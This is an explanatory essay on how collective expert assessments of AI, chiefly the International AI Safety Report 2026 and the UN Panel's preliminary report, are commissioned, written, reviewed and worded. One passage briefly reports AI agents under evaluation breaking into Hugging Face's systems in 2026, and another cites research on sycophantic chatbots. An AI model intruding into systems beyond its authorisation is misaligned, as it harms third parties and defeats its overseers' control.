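# Collective expert assessments of AI: how they are organised, labelled and read

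## What is a collective assessment of AI, and how is one written?

A collective assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a report in which many experts together judge what AI systems can do or what risks they pose. The experts read published research, weigh conflicting studies, and write down what the evidence supports, for readers who lack the time and training to do this themselves. They seldom run experiments for the report. Governments, the United Nations (UN), universities and independent groups all produce such reports, mostly for officials and legislators.

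Two of the most prominent collective assessments of AI appeared in 2026. In February, a team under the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the UK government had commissioned. On 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, published a preliminary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Universities also convene experts to assess AI, and Stanford University does so every five years through its AI100 project. A panel under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford published the project's third report, which is 127 pages long, on 10 November 2026. *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an article on the Argentine news site Infobae, covers that report.

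One passage of the Stanford report shows what writing an assessment involves. The panel put two experiments side by side. In the first (*Science*, 2026), people who talked with a chatbot designed to agree with them became less willing to settle conflicts and more convinced that they were right. In the second (*Nature*, 2025), when people could delegate a task to an AI system by giving it a general goal, such as earning more money, the share who acted honestly fell from 95% to as little as 12%. Separate teams ran these experiments to answer different questions. To turn this research into an assessment, the panel had to judge that the results belong together, how much weight each deserves, and what a legislator may conclude from both.

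A collective assessment differs from a survey of experts, in which each respondent answers alone and the organisers add up the answers. It also differs from an open letter, which a few people draft and others sign. The boundaries are not sharp, though, because a collective assessment can draw on a forecasting exercise. For the scenarios in their report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that collects forecasts from experts.

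Governments want these reports because of a problem that both Bengio's team and the UN Panel call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its citizens exposed. Most countries, including many advanced economies, also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The panel's members describe their report as a shared evidence base for the UN's member states.

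In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the resulting arrangement as a fragile equilibrium. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence for those assessments to be credible. Oweke cites climate change and biodiversity as fields where a good balance made collective action possible, though that may be a generous reading of climate policy. The tension between these needs helps to explain why the reports involve so many separate roles.

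### Who asked, who decided, and what a name on the list means

Readers often confuse who asked for a report, who decided its wording, and what the people named in it agreed to. A government may pay for a report without ever approving its text, and a famous scientist may be listed as a contributor without having written any of it.

The commissioner is the government or body that asks for a report and usually pays for it. Its written instruction, the mandate, sets the subject, the limits and the audience. For example, the UN General Assembly confined the Panel to the non-military domain, so the preliminary report does not cover autonomous weapons, and the Panel leaves out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it touches on military matters. Authors can also narrow the subject themselves. After what they call extensive consultation, Bengio and colleagues restricted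 the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Neither omission reflects a finding that the missing subject matters less.

A mandate may also rule out advice. The Assembly asked the Panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Bengio and colleagues likewise make no specific policy recommendations. The Stanford panel had or took more freedom to give advice, and Infobae singles out its call to treat the direction of AI as a collective decision.

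Two reports can look equally official even though governments negotiated the wording of only one. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, but Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team, under its chair, jointly had full discretion over the content. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims the same discretion, and in the panel's *FAQ* the UN says it has no right to review or approve the findings. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers, a short version for officials, line by line.

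Collective assessments differ most in what contributors agree to by being named. A contributor may endorse every sentence, consent to the publication of a text she would have written differently in places, or only have sent in comments that the writers were free to ignore. The word "consensus" covers the first two of these, so it means little unless the writers define it. Members of the UN Panel declare a "broad consensus" and add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Bengio and colleagues claim less. They state in their disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported the work.

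Publicity tends to blur the difference between supporting a report and endorsing its findings. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), an announcement from the organisers, described the report as "backed by" over 30 countries and international organisations. They had nominated experts to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback on the 2026 edition. This support does not mean that 30 governments agree with the findings.

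### The people involved

The chair leads the work and, in some projects, is responsible for the result. The writing team drafts the text and decides its wording. The team often starts from contributions, which are texts or judgements that one author or a small group prepares separately. Someone then has to combine them.

An advisory panel comments on drafts but does not decide the text. Governments may choose its members, who are therefore easy to mistake for delegates with a vote. For example, the Australian government's online edition of the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) names Liming Zhu as Australia's representative on the expert advisory panel. Zhu is a research director at Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. He could comment on drafts, but neither he nor the Australian government had control over the text.

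Reviewers, like advisory panel members, comment but do not make decisions. The main difference is that reviewers have a smaller job: they read all or part of a draft and send remarks. Some have closer ties to the writers than others. The Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute are all listed as civil society reviewers of the 2026 report, and each also employs a member of the report's writing team.

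The secretariat arranges meetings, circulates drafts and manages publication. Commissioners often supply its staff. Much of this work is clerical, but people who edit a text or take notes at a meeting can influence the final text. The UN Panel's arrangements address this. Three staff members of the United Nations University helped edit and draft the preliminary report, and they reported to the Panel on substance and language, although the university remained their administrative employer.

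### How Bengio's team made the International AI Safety Report 2026

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participating governments stated in the Bletchley Declaration that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, loss of control and threats to cybersecurity. World leaders at the summit also mandated an evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The UK government commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, hosts the secretariat, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues list 14 secretariat staff, nine at the Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

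The series began with an interim report in May 2024, the month of the next AI summit, in Seoul. The first full report followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, the organisers introduced Key Updates, shorter texts on particular developments. They published one on 15 October 2025 and another on 25 November. The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. The authors count the February 2026 report as the second full edition, leaving out the interim report.

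Planning ran from February to July 2025. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann advised the chair during that phase, then became consultants to the team. Drafting therefore probably began in earnest around the middle of 2025, and the whole process took about a year.

Bengio chairs the writing team of over 30 people, which includes two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most work at universities, research institutes or think tanks, and none lists a developer of leading AI models as an employer.

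Review had two stages. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects; the acknowledgements contain the names of about 70 informal reviewers. The writers then assembled a consolidated draft and sent it to a wider circle:

- the Expert Advisory Panel, with members whom over 30 countries and international organisations had nominated;
- 24 senior advisers, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu;
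- representatives of industry and civil society, from 18 companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and about 30 other organisations.

Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team, chapter leads, lead writers and chair then considered the feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". Reviewers could therefore argue against a sentence but not block it, whether they worked for OpenAI or had been nominated by a government. The pages before the findings contain no list of comments and replies, so an outsider cannot tell which objections the writers turned down.

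The chair, Bengio, oversaw the report's development from beginning to end and has final responsibility for it. The same disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent his views. These statements are compatible because he is responsible for the text as a fair synthesis of research, and he may privately think some risk is larger or smaller than the synthesis suggests.

Bengio and colleagues use the report's best-known figure, "over 100" experts, for everyone who contributed or gave guidance. Only about a third of that number are on the writing team. The figure "over 30 countries and international organisations" counts nominators, and those listed are 29 countries plus the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not on the list, but the list is introduced with "including", so it may be incomplete. This doesn't make the figures false, but they don't mean that a hundred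 experts wrote the report or that thirty countries agreed to it.

### How the UN Panel made its preliminary report

The UN took a more formal route. In 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI, whose final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a permanent scientific panel. Member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly established the Panel in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning…* (2025), which it adopted by consensus, meaning without a vote.

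Under the Assembly's resolution, the Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not join. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and may elect up to three vice-chairs. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest and commit to substantial work, "including meeting, drafting and reviewing". The members are thus meant to write the Panel's reports, unlike the nominees on Bengio's advisory panel.

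An open call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for every seat. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Trump administration objected. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, the US representative, Lovelace, criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members and said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The first complaint is narrower and easier to examine. Guterres published his criteria and the number of applicants, but choosing among 2,600 people still takes judgement, and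 the UN's published account of the selection gives no reasons for individual choices.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting where the Panel has to present its work, was due to open in Geneva on 6 July, which left about three months for writing. Members held one three-day plenary meeting in person and more than 60 virtual meetings, or at least three a week. Besides the three drafting and editing staff, the secretariat included nine rapporteurs from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the human rights office.

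The haste shows in the list of references. It has 386 numbered entries but fewer than 386 works, because the same volume of the OECD's PISA study of school pupils appears under three different numbers and several other works appear twice. Most likely, separate groups prepared the seven chapters of findings by domain, each with its own sources, and nobody had time to merge the lists properly. This is a small flaw and does not affect the findings.

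In its account of the process, the Panel describes meetings among its members but no outside review like the one Bengio's team organised. It says the preliminary report lays the ground for "wider consultation with external experts". In the FAQ, the Panel's first milestone is still an "inaugural annual report" for Geneva, but the label had changed by the day of publication. In a press release of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the text initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027.

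### The two processes compared

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Summit at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 26 August 2025 |
| Commissioner | UK government | UN General Assembly |
| Writers | Writing team of over 30, under one chair | 40 Panel members, under two co-chairs |
| Wider circle | "Over 100" experts in all | Secretariat, including three drafting staff and nine rapporteurs |
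| Review | Outside specialists; then advisory panel, senior advisers, industry and civil society | Members' own discussion, in over 60 virtual meetings and one three-day plenary |
| Time taken | About a year, including planning | About three months from the first meeting |
| Final responsibility | The chair | The Panel as a body |
| Publication | February 2026 | 1 July 2026 |

Bengio's team had more time and many more outside readers than the UN Panel. The Panel has the stronger formal basis, since the General Assembly created it, appointed its members and gave it a regular slot at an intergovernmental meeting. One person is responsible for the whole International AI Safety Report, while responsibility for the Panel's report is shared among 40 members, none of whom committed to endorsing every point.

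Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both senior advisers on the report, are members of the Panel. The Panel also cites the February report, including in its passage on the evidence dilemma, the idea around which Bengio and colleagues built their executive summary. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed their scope partly to complement the Panel. The overlap is natural in a field with few senior people, but it means that a claim found in both reports has less than two independent confirmations.

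On 21 September 2026, in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York, the Panel released its first thematic brief, a short assessment of a single issue. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The brief came out about two months after OpenAI confirmed the breach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), describes it as an "advance unedited version". The Panel has announced on its *Preliminary Report* web page that its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The February 2026 report remains the latest full edition in Bengio's series.

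## How should separately written contributions be organised into one report?

Bengio's writing team worked all its material into a single text. The members of the UN Panel seem to have drafted their chapters in separate groups and combined the chapters near the end. This choice affects what a reader can check, such as who wrote a sentence or whether two chapters use a word in the same sense.

Editors organise most reports on AI in one of five ways: they publish signed sections, give every chapter the same template, merge everything into one text, collect individual essays, or pool forecasts with the reasons behind them.

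### Signed sections

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) is a well-known example, published by a group at Stanford University in August 2021. It introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report groups its 26 sections under four headings: capabilities, applications, technology and society. More than 100 people contributed, and each section names its own authors, so a reader who doubts a claim about the environment, for example, can see who made it and look up what else they have published.

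*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) connects its 26 sections through an 18-page introduction. This structure has aged better than the findings, which are mostly out of date because the main example of a large model was GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020. The introduction defines "foundation model" once for the whole report and explains why it rejects the alternatives. It considers "language model" too narrow, and "general-purpose model" leaves out the fact that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it. (Bengio's team later chose "general-purpose AI" anyway.) Whenever the introduction touches on a subject that has its own section, it gives that section's number and a short name. For example, it claims that every adapted model inherits the defects of the original, and refers readers to the sections on fairness and the ethics of scale for the argument.

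*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* contains few joint judgements because separate groups wrote its sections. The abstract opens with the claim, made in the name of all the authors, that AI is undergoing a "paradigm shift", and a reader cannot tell whether the people who wrote about robotics or philosophy would have put it so strongly. The report also does not rank its subjects. The section on law runs to eight pages and the one on misuse to four, which probably reflects how much the authors had to say more than the size of the risks.

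### Chapters on a shared template

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, used a stricter structure for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, chose 24 experienced researchers to work with her, and they divided the subject into 17 chapters, from reasoning to geopolitics. Every chapter has the same five parts: main takeaways, context and history, current state and trends, research challenges, and community opinion (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). Readers can therefore find the unsolved problems in the same place in each chapter.

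In AAAI (2025), named chairs head the chapters. The report also names 15 additional contributors and the chapter each helped with, including Bengio for the chapter on artificial general intelligence. The list of panel members doesn't show which chapters they worked on, so a reader can't identify everyone who contributed to a given chapter.

The most unusual feature is the "community opinion" part that ends each chapter. It gives results from the AAAI office's survey of the wider field, so readers can compare the panel's views with those of other researchers. The survey had 475 respondents, two thirds of them academics and just over half in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% took the questions on embodied AI, which deals with systems that have a physical body, such as robots. Alan Mackworth, who chaired that chapter, warns that these respondents had selected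 themselves. Three quarters of them, or about 110 of the 475, agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research.

Other chapters lack the warning. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, presents his results as the views of "the AAAI community". The chapter on AI agents gives percentages without the number of respondents. Most of the percentages fit a group of 167, about a third of everyone surveyed who responded (the reported 68.86% matches 115 of 167, and 59.88% matches 100). The template set the headings but not the survey questions, which differ between chapters, so readers can't use the results to compare, for example, how worried researchers are about evaluation and about ethics.

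### One merged text

The International AI Safety Report merges the separate contributions into one text. Bengio and colleagues list the writers by role. There are three main chapters and three chapter leads, but the list does not match the leads or the other writers to chapters, so readers cannot learn from the front matter who drafted section 2.1.3, on cyberattacks.

In return, readers get one voice, one glossary and one place for each risk. The team can also apply a single standard of evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that the 2025 edition did not require its sources to have passed peer review. The writers instead judged each source's originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations. Bommasani separates evidence synthesis (gathering and sorting research findings) from consensus formation (scientists working towards general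 agreement). He calls the report the best available synthesis for AI policy and argues that its team should not also take on consensus formation. He has worked on such reports himself, as first author of Stanford's 2021 report and a member of the writing group for the 2026 edition.

When thirty people's contributions are merged into one text, readers cannot tell a sentence that all of them believe from one that two of them argued over for a week.

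### Collected essays

The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina regularly asks experts to write about the effects of digital technology. Its 2026 report, on human resilience in the age of AI, is the 52nd in a series. It produced 49 of its reports with the Pew Research Center. The center invited more than 4,000 experts to contribute to the 2026 report between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026 (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). According to the center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026), 386 responded, fewer than one in ten, and more than 160 of them wrote essays.

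When experts write separate signed essays, readers can trace every word to its author, and no contributor has to soften a view to suit a colleague. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' Insights on the Digital Future* gives individual essays their own pages, including one from March 2026 in which Stefaan Verhulst calls for "humans-first" technological design and governance.

Nobody weighed the essays against one another. Two essayists may rely on incompatible facts, and the reader has to notice. Few people will read 160 essays, so most will depend on the summary. The Center calls its sample nonrandom and the exercise a "non-scientific canvassing". A collection like this is good for finding arguments that an editor might not have thought of, but it cannot show how common those arguments are among experts.

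### Pooled forecasts with written reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people for forecasts over three years. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 "superforecasters", people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Panellists give numerical forecasts and write down their reasons. The organisers report the median, the forecast with half the panel above it and half below.

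Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of these reasons. In that first report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A median alone does not show the variation in the forecasts, about half of which came from individual experts' uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts.

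Because the panel continues, readers can follow how its opinion changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how the organisers repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time in June 2026. The reasons behind the numbers are harder to follow. The institute has published one superforecaster's full reasoning on the Millennium problems and on self-driving vehicles, but there is no single argument behind a median. If half the panel expects very fast progress and half expects very slow progress, the median can be a forecast that hardly anyone believes.

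### What goes wrong when the parts come together

Repetition is the most visible failure. In one small example, the UN Panel's reference list gives the same OECD volume three numbers. The greater danger is that a reader who finds one study cited in three chapters may count it as three findings.

Editors who try to avoid repetition can create gaps. In AAAI's chapter on factuality, Kautz leaves respect for human values to "many other sections" without naming one. He refers readers to the chapter on reasoning for more on robustness in generative AI and on chain-of-thought prompting, which breaks a question into smaller steps. That chapter never mentions chain-of-thought, and it mentions robustness only in connection with mathematical proofs about neural networks.

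Separately written chapters can also define the same term differently. In the AAAI report's chapter on evaluation, led by Karen Myers, "alignment" is a current name for directability, meaning that users can control a system and modify its behaviour. In the chapter on ethics and safety, led by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, the alignment problem is to ensure that AI systems "help to bring about futures that humans prefer". A system that perfectly obeys a fraudster is aligned in the first sense but not in the second, so anyone who quotes the report on alignment has to say which chapter they mean.

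Chapters sometimes conflict without anyone noticing. Kautz recommends asking a model to explain the steps of its reasoning, to make it easier to understand. But the chairs of the reasoning chapter list as open questions whether such reasoning can be trusted and how well anyone can explain it. Both positions are defensible, and either chapter could have included a sentence pointing readers to the other.

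The strength of the evidence often varies between chapters, and a uniform layout makes this harder to see. The AAAI chapter on factuality has 20 references, while the one on agents has three: a paper by a contributor to the chapter, a textbook by one of its chairs and a Google white paper.

The most damaging failure is a summary that claims more than the chapters support, since most people read only the summary. The AAAI report's factuality chapter opens with a summary calling improved factuality and trustworthiness "the single largest topic of AI research today", but the first takeaway below it says "arguably the biggest area". The same summary describes "most scientists" as pessimistic about an early solution, based on about 60% of the survey respondents who answered. Journalists can exaggerate further. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* opens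 by crediting the report's findings to "a panel of hundreds", though it later gives the right number, 24.

The essay and forecast formats have the same problem. Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the "vast majority" of respondents call for a coordinated resilience infrastructure, while the Center's own page says "the majority". If the call comes from the essays, it comes from at most a little over 40% of respondents, since the others did not write one.

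LEAP's organisers asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. They then reported the answers as probabilities, which made it seem that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the expected share of the panel and the probability are different quantities. Someone may be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for correcting both the report and that post.

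A later complaint concerned the fifth wave of forecasts, in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's full report is far more cautious than its short post about when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark. Good Judgment has an interest here because it promotes superforecasters, but anyone can check the complaint by comparing the two texts.

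### Remedies, in the order in which editors need them

Most of these failures begin before anyone writes, so the first remedy is a common list of questions. Each contributor answers all of them, or says that they have no basis for an answer. Contributors should also state what kind of evidence they have and, on a shared scale, how confident they are. One model is the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which, as Bommasani describes, ties standard terms for uncertainty to ranges of likelihood so that "likely" means the same in every chapter.

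Contributors should receive a shared glossary with the questions. It only needs to define the words the answers depend on. A contributor who needs a different meaning should use a different word and explain why, as Stanford's "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" does for the term "foundation model". A glossary compiled at the end comes too late, because contributors have already used the words in their own ways.

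Once the drafts arrive, the editors list the findings and assign each one to a section. That section gives the study, the figure and its limitations in full, and other sections refer to it by number. Somebody then has to follow every cross-reference and confirm that the material is there. In the AAAI report, that check would have shown within a few minutes that the passage on chain-of-thought was missing.

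The report should name who wrote each section, even if the contributions are merged into one text. A short table at the back listing each section's drafters and reviewers is enough. Some contributors will write less freely under their own names, especially if they work for a government or an AI company, so editors may have to accept a few unsigned passages.

The synthesis is a separate piece of writing and needs its own authors. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), which draws on round-table discussions with researchers, has a good model sentence, which states that the discussions influenced the ideas in the report but that the ideas are the writers' own and not the participants'. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) is less clear. Its 11 authors combined what they heard at a workshop of 22 experts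 with their own later analysis, so a reader cannot easily tell whether a given point came from the workshop or from the writers.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed that separate bodies write the contributions and the synthesis. Four working groups would publish their own reports twice a year, and an expert committee would draft the annual synthesis from them, including "all credible positions on an issue". Anyone could then compare the synthesis with its sources. The General Assembly chose a simpler structure, with one panel of 40 members.

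The last step is to link each claim in the summary to the section that supports it and state how many people or studies are behind it. Bengio and colleagues open with a page of key developments that lacks such links. An editor who did not write the summary should follow each link and check that the claim is no stronger than the section, and that qualifiers such as "arguably" have not been dropped.

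For a report aimed at officials, the best arrangement is probably one text organised by question, with the signed contributions in an annex. Officials get a single account, and specialists can check it against the contributions. This recommendation is based on the failures described above, not on a trial. The arrangement also takes time, and the UN Panel, which had about three months to write, would have struggled to do it.

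### Why contributors should write before they read each other

If forty experts agree, it matters whether they reached the same view separately or took it from one another, and we can calculate how much it matters with a statistical formula.

Suppose that *n* experts each estimate the same quantity, such as the share of companies that will suffer an AI-assisted attack next year, and the editors report the average. Each expert's error has a variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the variance of the average is σ²/*n*. If the errors are related, less cancels. Let *r* be the average correlation between two experts' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the average is then:

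σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The number of unrelated experts whose average would be equally accurate, the effective number of independent judgements, follows by setting this equal to σ² divided by that number:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 40 experts and *r* = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, so the effective number is about 3.1. With 100 experts at the same correlation it rises only to 3.26, and it can never exceed 1/*r*, or 3.33. Lowering the correlation helps far more, since five experts with *r* = 0.1 have an effective number of about 3.6.

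The formula assumes that every expert's errors have the same variance and that the errors of every pair of experts are equally correlated. A plain average doesn't need the second assumption, because with equal variances only the average correlation matters. But if some experts are much more accurate than others, or if the correlation is concentrated in one close-knit group, a weighted average would do better than the formula suggests. The formula also assumes that errors are zero on average, so it leaves out any bias shared by a whole profession, which averaging doesn't remove.

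The figure of 0.3 is an illustration. Editors cannot work out the true value from the drafts, because the correlation is between contributors' errors, and nobody knows the errors until the answer is known. Contributors may agree closely because they are all right or because they have all read the same mistaken paper. LEAP has an advantage here, since many of its questions will eventually have answers, and its organisers could then measure how correlated the panellists' errors were.

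Contributors who see a colleague's draft first tend to start from its figures and sources, so one person's mistake becomes several people's. Writing separately makes their errors less correlated and leaves a record of what each person thought before the discussion. It cannot make their errors fully independent, since experts in a small field read the same papers and sit on the same panels. Russell, Conitzer and Thomas Dietterich, for example, were members of AAAI's panel and are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

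Discussion helps people find errors of fact, but it should come after contributors have written their drafts. Contributors submit by a common date, the secretariat releases all the drafts at once, and the group then meets. Afterwards contributors may revise, and the editors keep both versions. AAAI's panel instead held monthly calls for all its members throughout the project. That probably made the chapters more consistent, but it also makes agreement between two chapters weaker evidence.

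### An example: does AI help novices carry out cyberattacks?

The five contributions below are invented, and so are their figures. First, author by author:

- A trains security staff and ran an exercise with 40 office workers. Of the 20 who had an AI assistant, 12 broke into a test computer, against 6 of the 20 who had only a search engine. A concludes that AI helps novices.
- B analyses crime for a security company. In its case files, criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails and malicious code. B concludes that AI helps attackers, most of whom had committed similar crimes before.
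- C evaluates AI models at a university. One model, working alone, solved 70% of a set of hacking puzzles. C concludes that novices can now carry out attacks.
- D investigates cybercrime for the police and also describes fraudulent emails, including two of B's cases. D concludes that AI changes little, because beginners could already buy ready-made attack kits.
- E, an economist, sees a 40% chance that an unskilled person will use AI to carry out a serious attack before the end of 2028, and relies mainly on C's published results.

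Arranging the five signed contributions by question gives a different impression than a quick summary does. Four of the five seem to say that AI helps novices carry out cyberattacks. An editor summarising them quickly would write that most experts agree on this, and the contributions would appear to support that claim.

| Question | What the contributions offer | What the editors can write |
|---|---|---|
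| Who is a novice? | A: office workers. B: mostly experienced criminals. C: no people at all | Only A tested novices |
| Which part of an attack? | A: breaking in. B and D: emails and code. C: puzzles | Nobody shows a novice completing a whole attack |
| Helpful compared with what? | A: a search engine. D: a ready-made kit | AI may beat a search engine; nobody compared it with a kit |
| What kind of evidence? | A: a small experiment. B and D: case files that overlap. C: a test of a model | Fewer separate sources than contributors |
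| What comes next? | E: 40% by the end of 2028, based on C | One person's forecast, with its basis |

A and D no longer contradict each other, because they compare AI with different things. Their remaining difference comes from missing data, which an experiment with attack kits could supply. The dispute over who counts as a novice is conceptual, so no experiment will settle it. Jackson and colleagues sort their open problems in the same way, and editors can mark each disagreement as empirical or conceptual in a word or two beside it.

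Jackson and colleagues point out that in a multi-stage cyberattack the later stages depend on success in the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has four stages and a novice has an even chance of passing each stage they reach. One attempt in 16, or about 6%, would succeed. An assistant that raises the chance of passing the break-in stage from 50% to 90% would raise the overall success rate to only about 11%. A summary that gave only the 90% figure would greatly overstate the danger.

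The editors might write, "In one small exercise, office workers with an AI assistant broke into a test computer twice as often as those with a search engine (A). With 20 people in each group, chance may explain part of the difference. We have no evidence on complete attacks by novices." The five contributions support this finding, but not the more quotable "most experts agree".

Evidence from real incidents needs to be sorted the same way. Bengio and colleagues write that more evidence has emerged of AI use in real-world cyberattacks, citing AI companies' security analyses of malicious actors and state-linked groups, many of whom are not novices. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without any novice, so that incident belongs under a separate question about what AI systems can do alone.

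Arranging material by question gives the editors more power over it. They may put D's remark about attack kits in the wrong row, or drop it because it fits none. Before publication, they should therefore send the finished page to all five contributors and ask each whether it represents their contribution fairly.

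## How should a report show that its authors disagree?

When editors send a finished page back to its contributors, some will object, and no rewording will satisfy everyone. The editors then have to tell readers what the people named in the report have agreed to and where they still disagree. Both the UN Panel and Bengio's team cover the agreement in a few lines of front matter, which need careful reading.

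### What "consensus" commits the authors to

In its strictest sense, consensus means unanimity, with every author accepting every finding. Neither the UN Panel nor Bengio's team claims this. Diplomats use the word more loosely. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution on the Panel by consensus, no state insisted on a vote, but a state can let a text pass without liking it.

The members of the UN AI Advisory Body, the temporary group that proposed the Panel, declared a "majority consensus" in the disclaimer to *Governing AI for Humanity*. The phrase is close to a contradiction, but "majority" at least means more than half. The members also affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings and recommendations.

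Two years later the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reused most of this disclaimer. They replaced "majority consensus" with "broad consensus" and dropped the reference to recommendations, since their mandate rules out prescribing policy. They kept "unilateral", though both groups almost certainly meant "unanimous". That slip is harmless, but changing "majority" to "broad" makes the disclaimer less informative, because "broad" has no numerical definition. It could mean 35 of the 40 members or 25.

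The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, has a more careful formula for its task forces, groups of experts who write policy advice together. Members are asked to join a consensus, which means endorsing "the general policy thrust and judgments reached by the group", but not necessarily every finding and recommendation. *US Strategy for Pakistan and Afghanistan*, by Armitage, Berger and Markey, prints this qualification in full. The formula is useful because members could also put forward "an additional or a dissenting view", under the terms printed in a report on innovation (Council on Foreign Relations, 2019). Observers join the discussions without signing, according to *U.S. Economic Security*, a 2025 task force report by Muzinich, Raimondo and colleagues. A reader can therefore distinguish members who signed, members who signed with a reservation, and people who only observed.

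Bengio's series works differently again, because its chair has final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures. The chair and the secretariat must try to reach consensus among the Expert Advisory Panel, but if they fail, he decides, so the text could stand even if most of the panel objected to it. Panel members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

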